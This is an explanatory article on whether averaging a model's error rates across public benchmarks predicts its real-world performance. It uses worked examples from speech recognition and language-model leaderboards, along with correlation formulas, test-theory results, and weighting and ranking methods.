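# Does average error over many public benchmarks predict a machine-learning model's real-world performance?

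## What a benchmark average is and what it is asked to predict

Machine-learning models are computer programs that learn from examples how to do tasks such as transcribing speech, naming the object in a photograph or answering questions. People choosing between models usually run each one on the same test material and count its mistakes. One test can mislead, so developers and independent testers often run the models on several public tests and average the results. If model A has a lower average error than model B, engineers and buyers expect A to make fewer errors in a call centre or clinic as well.

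Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues at Facebook turned this expectation into a testable claim about automatic speech recognition (ASR), the conversion of speech into text. In *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR* (2021, first released in 2020), they claimed that average error over a large enough set of public benchmarks "provides a good proxy for performance on real-world noisy data". A proxy is a measure used in place of the one that matters because it is easier to obtain.

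### Benchmarks and error rates

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with reference answers and a scoring rule, used to compare models. The items make up the test set, which developers should keep apart from the training data, the examples from which a model learns. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the format to the late 1980s. After funding much artificial intelligence research that fell far short of its promises, DARPA, the US defence research agency, began to give researchers concrete problems and public data, and to score their programs on examples held back from them. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji and colleagues, 2021) includes a social condition in its definition: a dataset and a metric become a benchmark when a community of researchers adopts them as a shared framework for comparing methods.

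A model's error rate is the share of test items it gets wrong. MNIST, an old benchmark of handwritten digits, has 10,000 test images. The best models now misread about 13 of them, an error rate of about 0.13%.

Speech needs a different count, because a model can output more words than the speaker said, or fewer. The standard measure is the word error rate (WER). A scoring program lines up the model's output with a reference transcript and counts the words that the model substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). It then divides the total by the number of words in the reference (N), as in the formula in NIST's *ASR Metrics*, a presentation from the US standards institute:

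WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says "the nurse will call you back on Friday morning" and a model outputs "the nurse will call back on a Friday warning".

| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | the | nurse | will | call | you | back | on | – | Friday | morning |
| Output | the | nurse | will | call | – | back | on | a | Friday | warning |
| Error | | | | | deletion | | | insertion | | substitution |

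The reference has nine words and the output has three errors, so the WER is 3/9, or 33%. Insertions count as errors but don't increase the reference's word count, so a WER can exceed 100%.

The program looks for the alignment with the fewest errors, and several alignments may tie. *A text-to-text Alignment Algorithm* (2025) gives the example of "some things are worth noting", transcribed as "something worth nothing period". Eleven alignments tie at five errors over five reference words. The WER is 100% under all of them, although they differ in which words they mark as wrong.

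WER also counts every error equally. In the nurse's message, the stray "a" does no harm and "warning" for "morning" loses the time of the call, yet each error adds eleven points.

### From several scores to one

A benchmark average combines a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number. By default it is the plain mean, which weights every benchmark equally regardless of test set size. The alternative is to pool all the test items and compute a single error rate. The two methods can rank models differently. For example, two invented models could be tested on two test sets, one with 1,000 words from meetings and one with 9,000 words from audiobooks.

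| | Meetings (1,000 words) | Audiobooks (9,000 words) | Mean over benchmarks | Pooled over words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% (200 errors) | 4% (360 errors) | 12% | 5.6% |
| Model B | 10% (100 errors) | 6% (540 errors) | 8% | 6.4% |

Model B does better on the mean, and model A does better on the pooled count. Both calculations are correct, but they weight the settings differently. Pooling gives audiobooks nine-tenths of the weight only because there are more audiobook recordings, while the plain mean gives each setting half. A company that transcribes only meetings should use just the meeting results in the first column.

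The AI company Hugging Face runs the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech-recognition models that included 86 systems in March 2026 (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, *Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2025). Its main ranking uses Average WER, the plain mean of a model's word error rates on English test sets of short clips from sources such as audiobooks, meetings, TED talks and the European Parliament. The smallest set holds 3 hours of audio and the largest, from financial meetings, holds 100 hours, which would be more than half of the total if the sets were pooled. Before scoring, the organisers remove punctuation, capitals and filler words and standardise numbers, so that a model does not lose points for writing "zero" where the transcript has "0". Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) confirms that the average covers only public datasets by default.

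For language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, a widely cited equivalent is the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). The index reports scores rather than errors, so higher is better. The company warns that the index "may not apply directly to every use case". For example, Raschka's page *AA Intelligence Index* lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 in November 2026, but Raschka's own category figures for the model range from 13.0 in science to 40.6 in knowledge work, so a chemist and an office manager could expect rather different performance from it.

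Giving each benchmark equal weight also requires deciding what counts as one benchmark. Likhomanenko and colleagues first averaged the two test sets from the same audiobook collection, and likewise the two sets of telephone calls, so that neither source would count double. Other weights and scales can change the ranking again.

### Order, level and benefit

The average is useful only insofar as it predicts performance on target data, meaning data from the setting where people will use the model, or the closest available sample of it. For Likhomanenko and colleagues, the target data were transcribed social media videos that they held in-house. Target data nearly always differ from the data on which developers trained or tested the model, and any such difference is called distribution shift. For example, the speakers may have other accents, the microphones may be cheaper, or the invoices may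 have a new layout.

People who call a benchmark average a "good proxy" can mean three things, and they seldom specify which. They may mean that the average ranks models as the target data would, or that the error rate on the benchmarks is close to the error rate in use. The most ambitious claim is that the model with the better average will do its users more good, whether by saving time or by avoiding harmful mistakes.

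Order can hold while level fails badly, as with these three invented speech models.

| | Benchmark average (WER) | Target data (WER) |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 5% | 18% |
| Model Y | 8% | 24% |
| Model Z | 12% | 35% |

The ranking is the same in both columns, so a buyer who has already decided to get one of the three will correctly pick X. But the benchmark average would mislead a hospital that can do without a human proofreader only if the error rate stays under 10%. X and Y both meet that limit on the average, but none of the three comes close on the hospital's own recordings, so the right decision is to buy nothing.

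ImageNet is a large public collection of labelled photographs. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt its test set using the original procedure, models scored about 11 to 14 percentage points lower but kept their ranking. They conclude that inferences from ImageNet are much safer for rankings than for absolute scores. Moritz Hardt comes to a similar view in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, but with a reservation that bears directly on averages. Hardt thinks this stability does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks for language models, where adding a few weak models to the comparison can reorder the leaders.

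An average can fail to predict benefit even when it predicts order and level, because an error count leaves out the errors' consequences. In *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), clinicians compared what doctors and patients said with what speech recognisers wrote, and labelled each discrepancy as having no, minimal or significant clinical impact. WER and the other existing metrics tested correlated poorly with these labels. An average may also omit something the user cares about more than accuracy, such as speed. In Srivastav and colleagues' leaderboard results, the first-place model had an average WER of 5.42% and the tenth-place model 6.05%, but the tenth transcribed audio more than six times as fast, so it may well be the better choice for live captions.

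Freiesleben and Zezulka add that any rule for turning scores into decisions must reflect utility, treat subgroups fairly and have no harmful effects on the wider system. For example, two models with the same 5% error rate are not equally good for a public helpline if one spreads its errors evenly across callers and the other makes most of them on callers with one regional accent.

### r² and rank correlation

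Researchers who test a proxy usually report how closely its values agree with those of the quantity it stands in for, and the two common measures of agreement support different claims.

If each model is plotted as a point, with its benchmark average on one axis and its error on the target data on the other, r² is the share of the variation in target error that the best-fitting straight line accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). For models X, Y and Z, the best line puts target error at about 2.4 times the benchmark average plus 5.3 points, and r² is 0.99, even though the benchmark average understates the real error by a factor of about three. A high r² means that somebody who already has target results for a few models could fit a line and use it to convert the averages of similar models into fair forecasts. It does not mean that the averages themselves are close to the target error.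 The value would also be just as high if the models with low benchmark error had high target error, in an equally straight line, because r² does not depend on whether the line slopes up or down.

Rank correlation discards the sizes of the numbers and compares only the order, from 1 for the same order to -1 for the exact reverse. In the most common version, Spearman's, one takes the difference d between each model's two ranks and computes

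1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models. For X, Y and Z every d is zero and the result is 1. If X and Y changed places on the target data, the sum of d² would be 2 and the correlation would drop to 0.5.

Both measures are easy to overinterpret. Two rankings of three models will match by chance one time in six, so a perfect rank correlation over three models is weak evidence. A swap also counts the same whether the two models' scores are far apart or nearly equal. The top three systems in the results of Srivastav and colleagues had Average WERs of 5.42%, 5.47% and 5.52%, and a user would hardly notice if their order changed. Neither measure accounts for benefit unless someone has measured it and compared it with the benchmark average.

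### Construct validity and predictive validity

Psychologists met the same problem with intelligence and personality tests, and machine-learning researchers have borrowed their vocabulary. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about a phenomenon such as "reasoning". Predictive validity is whether the score forecasts an outcome, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) takes to be performance in deployment for AI systems.

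A test can measure one skill well without predicting performance on a related task, and it can predict performance on a task it doesn't measure. Bean and colleagues mention school mathematics competitions that forbid calculators, so the questions use numbers that are easy to handle. Such a test may be a fair measure of mathematical reasoning without predicting how well a language model copes with large, awkward numbers. A test of audiobook transcription doesn't measure the transcription of telephone calls, but it predicts performance on calls if the models that do well on audiobooks also do well on calls. Likhomanenko and colleagues make a similar claim about prediction, that the average error over enough public benchmarks moves with the error on social-media video, even if none of the benchmarks resemble it. That claim can be settled by results on the target data, but not by arguments about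 how realistic the benchmarks look.

Such results are uncommon. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Of the articles, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

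## The statistical case for averaging, and its limits

Every benchmark has quirks that favour some models. One speech test set may consist mostly of American voices and another mostly of legal vocabulary, and a model trained on similar material will do better on that set than on others. The case for averaging is that these advantages differ between benchmarks and so partly cancel, while a model's general quality affects its score on every benchmark.

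### General and specific components

Suppose that a model's error rate on a benchmark is the sum of three parts:

error on benchmark j = d_j + g + s_j

The difficulty d_j is the same for every model. The general component g is the difference in error, in percentage points, between this model and the average model that applies to every test. The specific component s_j is the additional difference that applies only to benchmark j. Negative values of g and s_j mean fewer errors.

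Two hypothetical speech models, P and Q, have g values of −1 and +1, so P is better by two points.

| | Difficulty | P's specific component | P's error | Q's specific component | Q's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 6 | +3 | 8 | −3 | 4 |
| Talks | 10 | −2 | 7 | +2 | 13 |
| Meetings | 14 | +1 | 14 | −1 | 14 |
| Telephone calls | 18 | −2 | 15 | +2 | 21 |
| Mean | 12 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 13 |

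Someone who tested only on audiobooks would pick Q, and someone who tested only on meetings would see no difference. The mean gets the two-point gap exactly right, but only because the specific components in this example add up to zero. With real benchmarks, their average tends to get closer to zero as the number of benchmarks grows, but it may not reach it.

This picture fits at least some real data. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 language models' answers to the questions in six benchmarks. They chose one general component plus one specific component per benchmark as the best balance of fit, prediction and simplicity. The specific components also capture real differences between models. Models tuned to follow instructions did much better on the component specific to an instruction-following test, and worse on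 the one specific to a test of "soft reasoning".

### The correlation with the target

On the target data, let the model's error be the target's own difficulty, plus the same g, plus a target-specific component u. Assume for now that g, u and all the s are unrelated to one another. The correlation between the benchmark average and the target error then follows from three quantities. (Correlation here means the ordinary coefficient r, whose square is r².)

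The average and the target have only g in common, so their covariance, the extent to which they vary together, is var(g), the variance of g across models. The variance of the target error is var(g) + var(u), because the variances of unrelated quantities add up. The variance of the average is var(g) + var(s)/k, where k is the number of benchmarks, because the mean of k unrelated quantities varies only one k-th as much as each of them. Difficulties shift all models equally and drop out. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the two variances gives

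r = var(g) / √[(var(g) + var(s)/k) × (var(g) + var(u))]

If all three variances equal 1, a single benchmark correlates with the target at 1/√(2 × 2), or 0.50. Averaging five benchmarks raises the correlation to 0.65, averaging ten raises it to 0.67, and averaging a hundred raises it to 0.70. The correlation cannot exceed 0.71, however many benchmarks are averaged.

The reason for the ceiling is easier to see with the formula split in two:

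r = √[var(g) / (var(g) + var(s)/k)] × √[var(g) / (var(g) + var(u))]

The left-hand factor is the correlation between the average and g. It rises from 0.71 with one benchmark to 0.95 with ten, and approaches 1 as more are added. The right-hand factor is the correlation between g and the target, and it stays at 0.71 because it doesn't depend on k. Someone who knew every model's general quality perfectly would still not know how well each one performs on this user's accents, microphones or invoices.

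If the components are normally distributed, a correlation of r means that the average ranks the better of two randomly chosen models higher with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π. This probability is 67% with one benchmark and 74% with ten, and it approaches 75% as more are added, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

*YourBench* (2025), which presents a tool for generating benchmarks from documents, includes a case in which averaging worked very well. The study generated new versions of seven subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and ran eight models on both the old and the new questions. Across the 56 pairs of model and subject, old and new scores correlated at only 0.38. When each model's scores were averaged over the seven subjects, the old and new questions ranked the models identically. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of averaging, because differences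 in difficulty between subjects lower the correlation but don't affect the ranking of averages. The new questions also imitated the old ones more closely than real-world tasks usually resemble a benchmark.

Equal variances are a convenient assumption, but some data roughly fit it. If the variances are equal, any two benchmarks correlate at 0.50, and *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) found an average rank correlation of 0.487 between benchmarks of AI for the physical world. In the data of Hardy and colleagues, benchmark difficulty accounts for 43% of the variation in scores, stable differences between models for about 27%, and differences that depend on the benchmark, together with unexplained variation, for about 30%. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports a higher mean rank correlation, 0.79, between benchmarks of language models. If u were as small as this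 correlation suggests s is, the ceiling would be 0.89. But correlations between benchmarks contain no information about u, and estimating it requires testing several models on target data.

### The source of the argument in mental testing

Psychologists worked out this arithmetic over a century ago for examinations. In their classical theory, a person's test score is a true score plus an accidental error, and the errors in different tests are unrelated. Charles Spearman and William Brown, writing separately in 1910, published the formula that now carries both their names. It predicts the reliability of a lengthened test, meaning how closely scores on two comparable versions would agree. If one part has reliability R, then k such parts together have reliability

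R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

*Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook on selecting staff, gives the example of a test whose reliability rises from 0.50 to 0.67 when its length doubles. For benchmarks, R is the correlation between any two benchmarks, and R_k is the square of the left-hand factor above. If R is 0.50, the average of ten benchmarks has a reliability of 0.91.

A highly reliable test can still predict an outcome poorly. *Procedures in employment psychology* also gives a formula for how well a lengthened test predicts an outcome such as job performance, which is the benchmark formula with different symbols. For a test with reliability 0.50 and a correlation of 0.40 with the outcome, the book calculates that doubling the length raises the correlation to 0.46. It prints 0.76 for a test twenty times as long, but its formula gives about 0.55, and lengthening the test cannot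 raise the correlation above 0.57.

The textbook also warns that the outcome may itself be unreliable, as foremen's ratings of their workers usually were. Target data can be unreliable too. If a company tests its candidate models on twenty minutes of calls, the results depend partly on which calls it happened to pick. This chance variation adds to u and lowers the measured correlation, even if the average would predict results on a full year of calls rather better.

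Benchmarks fit the theory less well than exam questions do, because an examiner can keep writing questions of the same kind. *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms* (2023) shows that the formula holds approximately for very long tests made of randomly selected items, but it does not obviously hold for short ones. A benchmark average is a short test by this standard (Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations), and its makers choose the benchmarks deliberately. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies the formula to a panel of five AI judges and treats the result as an upper bound, because judges from different companies aren't interchangeable.

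Brown himself doubted the central assumption that measurement errors are random. According to Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, he objected to it in 1910 and three years later reported data that he believed disproved it. Spearman answered that the theory applies only to "accidental" errors, not "regular" ones. He said that if a person was ill while taking both tests, so that the errors were linked, the investigator should design a better experiment. People who average public benchmarks seldom have that option, because they have to use existing ones.

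### Quirks that the benchmarks share

Many benchmarks may share a quirk. They may all consist of clean recordings, or they may all be public, which lets developers tune their models to the whole set. Part of each benchmark's specific component is then common to all of them, and averaging cannot remove it.

If the specific components of any two benchmarks have covariance c, the variance of the mean of k components is c + (var(s) − c)/k instead of var(s)/k. As k grows, this variance shrinks towards c instead of zero. The table compares c = 0 with c = 0.5, with all variances still equal to 1.

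| Number of benchmarks | Correlation with target, independent quirks | Correlation with target, shared quirks (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| No limit | 0.71 | 0.58 |

With shared quirks, ten benchmarks predict the target slightly worse than two independent ones would.

This is hard to notice because the correlation between any two benchmarks rises from 0.50 to 0.75, and the Spearman-Brown formula now puts the reliability of a ten-benchmark average at 0.97. Somebody with no target data would take this agreement as a sign that the average captures general quality, even though a third of what the benchmarks have in common is a quirk that the target lacks. Such shared quirks may be common. Hardy and colleagues found that every structure they tested, including the one with a general component, underestimated how strongly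 questions from different benchmarks are related. They attribute this to artefacts of the evaluation and to overlaps in ability that cut across benchmark labels.

The grader is another possible source of shared error. In many language-model benchmarks, a second language model judges the answers, and it may favor one system's style. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) derives a ceiling for such benchmarks from the same body of theory. Only adding judges, not questions, reduces the bias toward particular systems. By the same logic, ten benchmarks with the same judge share its bias.

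So an eleventh benchmark is worth adding only if it differs from the first ten. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) concludes that a new benchmark adds information when the existing ones jointly predict it poorly. This rule is sensible, but *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* points out that a benchmark can also be hard to predict because it is noisy. A quirk shared by the benchmarks does harm only if the target lacks it. For example, if every benchmark consists of telephone calls and the user also transcribes telephone calls, skill with telephone sound is part of g.

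### Choosing among the best models

So far the models have ranged from poor to excellent. Buyers usually choose from a shortlist of strong models, which differ much less in general quality but may still differ widely in their quirks. Suppose that var(g) falls to 0.1 among these models while var(s) and var(u) stay at 1. The average over ten independent benchmarks then correlates with the target at 0.1/√(0.2 × 1.1), or about 0.21.

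| Models compared | Quirks of the ten benchmarks | Correlation with target | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | independent | 0.67 | 74% |
| All | shared | 0.57 | 69% |
| Leading | independent | 0.21 | 57% |
| Leading | shared | 0.12 | 54% |

The benchmarks are the same in all four rows. A buyer can reliably use them to avoid weak models, but they are little better than chance for choosing between two good ones. Averaging still helps among the top models, where a single benchmark would give a correlation of only 0.09. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar gain on nine benchmarks. For closely ranked recent models, predictions based on eight other benchmarks matched the order on a held-out benchmark better than predictions based on four.

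Psychologists know this fall in correlation from admissions tests and call it range restriction. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated 1,000 applicants to a university that admits the fifth with the highest sum of test score and school grades. The test correlated with later success at 0.57 among all applicants and at 0.37 among those admitted. A small part of the drop arose because applicants with poor grades got in only if they had high test scores, and vice versa, so each measure masked the other's effect. Something similar happens among models at the top of a leaderboard, because some are there for their high general quality and others because the benchmarks happened to suit them.

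*Correction for Range Restriction* (Carretta and Ree, 2021), a report for the US Air Force, describes a study by Held and Foley that reduced the share of selected candidates from 100% to 10%. The correlation between aptitude scores and the outcome fell steadily as selection became stricter. Conversely, the report notes that studies comparing only very high and very low scorers can overstate a correlation. Adding a few obsolete models to a comparison of current ones can likewise produce a high correlation that doesn't help anyone choose among the current ones.

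The usual error in university admissions is to conclude from a weak correlation among admitted students that the test is useless, although it may have screened out weak applicants. The psychologist Cyril Burt called this a "time-honoured fallacy". Model buyers are more likely to make the opposite error of applying a correlation measured over models of every quality to their shortlist. Statistical corrections can estimate the correlation in the full group from the restricted one, but a buyer who has already ruled out the weak models needs the correlation among those that remain.

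Real rankings agree more about which models belong in the leading group than about their order within it. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models predict the effects of changes in companies, compares the ranking of 12 models on the benchmark with their ranking on real changes. The rank correlation was 0.92, and the same five models led both lists while the same three came last. But one model came second on the benchmark and fifth on the real changes, where the scores of the models in fourth to eighth place were very close. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked their 4,000 models by the estimated general component instead of the leaderboard average. About 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one of the roughly forty models in the top 1% stayed there. Their estimate of the general component isn't a true measure of performance on any target either, but the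 result shows how much the very top places depend on what else goes into the average.

Benchmarks also tend to be least precise for the best models. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimated how informative five benchmarks are at each level of ability, and all five were least informative about models at the top of their range. On one benchmark in *Balance of Benchmarks*, both models in some of the close pairs answered at least 171 of 180 questions correctly, and they differed by a single answer.

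### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that errors are additive, that there is a single general component, and that the target resembles the benchmarks about as much as they resemble one another. Any of these assumptions could be wrong.

Harder conditions often multiply error rates instead of adding a fixed amount to them. If background noise triples every model's error rate, two models with 2% and 4% on clean speech will have 6% and 12% on noisy speech, and the gap between them grows from two points to six. The noisy benchmark then has three times as much influence on the average as the clean one, even though nobody chose that weighting. When models are close to a perfect score, real differences in quality barely show in their error rates. *On the Assessment of Benchmark Suites for Algorithm Comparison* (2021) makes a related criticism, that classical test theory confounds the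 ability of the algorithms with the properties of the problems used to test them.

If there are two general components, adding benchmarks can make the forecast worse. Suppose skill with read speech and skill with conversation are unrelated, each with a variance of 1, and the target is conversation. One conversation benchmark correlates with the target at 0.50, as before. Averaging it with nine benchmarks of read speech lowers the correlation to 0.07. Even if the two skills correlate at 0.5, the average reaches only 0.39, so the buyer would get a better forecast from the conversation benchmark alone. In some fields there may be hardly any general component. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) ran a few language models on four safety benchmarks and attributed about 59% of the variance to particular models doing well or badly on particular benchmarks. It estimated the reliability of the overall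 ranking at 0.25, but with so few models the uncertainty interval ran from 0 to 0.88.

The target may also differ from all the benchmarks more than they differ from one another. If var(u) is 4 instead of 1, the ceiling falls from 0.71 to 0.45. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) objects to treating even the questions within one benchmark as a random sample of real use, because the relevant mix of questions depends on who is using the model and for what. The paper reports that models' results on different questions are correlated, and that accounting for this can change the rankings on major benchmarks.

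The target may just as well resemble one benchmark much more than the others. Suppose u has a covariance of 0.8 with that benchmark's specific component and 0 with those of the other nine, and all variances are 1. The similar benchmark alone then has a correlation of 0.90 with the target, while the average of all ten has a correlation of 0.73.

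## How scales, weights and missing scores change the ranking

The calculations so far have mostly used the plain mean of error rates, but other averages can put a different model first on the same results. Suppose model A gets 2% of the items wrong on an easy benchmark and 40% on a hard one, while model B gets 4% and 37% wrong. Model B has the lower plain mean (20.5% against 21%), but model A has the lower geometric mean (about 8.9% against 12.2%).

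| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 40% | 21.0 | 8.9 |
| Model B | 4% | 37% | 20.5 | 12.2 |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean of k numbers is the k-th root of their product (the square root for two numbers).

The arithmetic mean counts every percentage point of error equally. It ranks B above A because B's error rate is two points higher on the easy benchmark but three points lower on the hard one. The geometric mean compares error rates by their ratio, and it ranks A above B because B makes twice as many errors as A on the easy benchmark and only 7.5% fewer on the hard one.

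The arithmetic mean suits someone who works with equal amounts of both kinds of material. On 1,000 items of each kind, A would make 420 errors and B 410. The geometric mean suits someone who expects the ratio between two models' error rates to stay the same on new material, as it does when background noise triples every model's error rate. The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the error rates, so under those conditions the additive formula for general and specific components applies to those logarithms.

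A model with no errors on one benchmark gets a geometric mean error of zero, however badly it does on the others. The winner can also depend on whether the geometric mean is taken over errors or correct answers. Model A is right on 98% and 60% of the items and model B on 96% and 63%. A has the lower geometric mean of errors, but B has the higher geometric mean of correct answers, 77.8 against 76.7. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, avoid this inconsistency because swapping right and wrong only changes the sign. On that scale A averages 2.15 and B 1.86, so A wins.

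### Ranks instead of error rates

Some researchers have doubted that error rates from different datasets should be averaged at all. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, quotes Webb's 2000 remark that "it is debatable whether error rates in different domains are commensurable", meaning measurable on a common scale. Two percentage points of error on MNIST is about fifteen times the best models' total error, while a two-point improvement on a hard speech benchmark may be modest. Demšar makes an exception for related problems, such as databases on the same disease from several hospitals. An average of word error rates over several speech benchmarks is closer to that exception than an index that mixes coding with science questions.

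Demšar also objects that one extreme result can outweigh many ordinary ones. Demšar counted papers from a leading machine-learning conference between 1999 and 2003 and found that at most a tenth of the relevant papers in any year averaged over datasets. Demšar took this as a sign that researchers generally found such averages meaningless, but public leaderboards now use them by default.

The remedy is to rank the models on each dataset and average the ranks, giving tied models the mean of the places they occupy. Hull used rank-based tests in information retrieval in 1994, and Brazdil and Soares compared classification algorithms by average rank in 2000. Demšar's example compares four versions of the decision-tree program C4.5 on 14 datasets. Their average ranks were 1.96, 2.00, 2.89 and 3.14. Averaging the scores directly put the four versions in the same order.

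Ranks also come with a simple test of whether a difference could be luck. For k models on N datasets, two average ranks differ significantly if the gap is at least

q × √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

where q comes from a table and grows with the number of models. With four models and 14 datasets the gap must reach 1.25 at the usual 5% level, and even the best and worst versions of C4.5 were only 1.18 apart. For ten models on nine benchmarks, the formula requires a gap of about 4.5 places. Few neighbours on a leaderboard would pass.

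Ranks don't reflect the size of the gaps between scores. The best version led the second by 0.017 on one of Demšar's datasets and by 0.003 on another, and each lead counted as one place. A and B each win on one benchmark, so they tie at an average rank of 1.5, even though one model makes twice as many errors as the other on the benchmark it loses and only 7.5% fewer on the benchmark it wins.

A model's average rank also depends on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose we add a third model, either C, with error rates of 3% and 50%, or D, with error rates of 5% and 38%.

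| Models compared | A's average rank | B's average rank |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A, B and C | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| A, B and D | 2.0 | 1.5 |

A beats C on both benchmarks, and B beats D on both, so nobody would choose C or D. But adding C to the comparison makes A the winner, and adding D makes B the winner.

### Diverse benchmarks and stable rankings

No cleverer way of combining ranks can fully remove this problem. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat a collection of tests as an election in which the models are candidates and the tests are voters. They then apply a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With at least three models and three tests, no rule that uses only the rankings, and that works for every possible set of rankings, can meet all of these conditions:

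- No single test decides every comparison.
- A model that beats another on every test also beats it overall.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tests order those two.

Many rank-based leaderboards, including HELM, a large suite of language-model tests, order models by how often they beat the others. That rule breaks the third condition. Zhang and Hardt tested how much this could matter on eleven such benchmarks. They took the top fifth of the models on each benchmark and searched the remaining models for the additions that would change the order most. On more than half of the benchmarks, some model moved at least half the distance between first and last place. On the benchmarks with 26 models, however, the top fifth is about five models, so half the distance is only two places.

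The theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, because adding another model cannot change model A's mean. But averages are sensitive to how the tests are weighted, and the tests on which models' scores are most spread out have the most influence. Zhang and Hardt studied this on seven benchmarks by replacing some of a test's answer labels with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that test but keeps their order, so it has the same effect as giving the test less weight. They searched for the mixture of noise that would reorder the models most, and compared the resulting change in ranking with the benchmark's diversity, which ranges from 0 if all its tests rank the models identically to 1 if the tests don't agree at all.

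| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that changed order in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% |

Diversity and worst-case reordering correlated at 0.96. The worst cases are extreme, because the search could cut a test to about a hundredth of its weight. Two reasonable people might disagree by something closer to a factor of two. When every test had to keep at least half of its weight, 13% of the model pairs on OpenLLM still changed order, and one model moved by 45% of the ranking's length.

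Diverse benchmarks are less likely to share quirks, but Zhang and Hardt found that the more the benchmarks disagree, the more the winner depends on their weights. Stability alone doesn't make a set of benchmarks better, since a hundred copies of one benchmark would give a perfectly stable ranking but no more information than a single copy.

### Weights inside a single benchmark

A benchmark's score is already an average over different kinds of questions, and the mix of questions sets the weights. Suppose 80% of a biology test is about microbes and 20% is about plants. A model that answers 90% of the microbe questions and 40% of the plant questions correctly scores 80%. A second model that answers 80% of the microbe questions and 70% of the plant questions correctly scores 78%. If each subject made up half the test, the second model would rank first, with 75% to the first model's 65%.

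In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) looked for such imbalances in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, using 36 language models from five families. Few benchmarks come with a reliable division into subjects, so the researchers grouped questions on which a model's predicted answers were similar. They weighted each group by its share of the questions, and reduced that weight the further the model's accuracy on the group was from its overall accuracy. Their measure, Harmony, is the evenness (normalised entropy) of these weights. It is close to 1 when the model does about equally well on many groups of similar size, and low when one group contains most of the questions or when accuracy varies widely between groups.

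Next, the researchers removed questions that closely resembled others. Accuracy hardly changed on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. It changed substantially on PubMedQA, which has questions about biomedical research, and the change was often statistically significant. The results differed partly because the researchers removed only about 5% of the questions from the most even benchmarks and up to half from the least even ones. The rebalanced score may not predict real-world performance any better than the original. For example, a hospital whose questions are nearly all about one disease would want a test with the same imbalance.

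### Comparing models that took different tests

Ranking models by a plain mean requires a score for every model on every benchmark, but many scores are often missing. Suppose model M's only score is 88% on an easy benchmark and model N's only score is 50% on a hard one. Averaging the available scores puts M far ahead, although the two models were never tested on the same benchmark.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI publishes for language models, is designed for this situation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model has one capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which is high if a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. The expected score is

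score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 2, and their difficulties are 1 and 3. M scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts its capability one unit above that benchmark's difficulty, at 2. N scores 50% on the hard benchmark, which puts its capability equal to that benchmark's difficulty, at 3. N is therefore the stronger model, and the curve predicts that N would score 98% on the easy benchmark and M would score 12% on the hard one.

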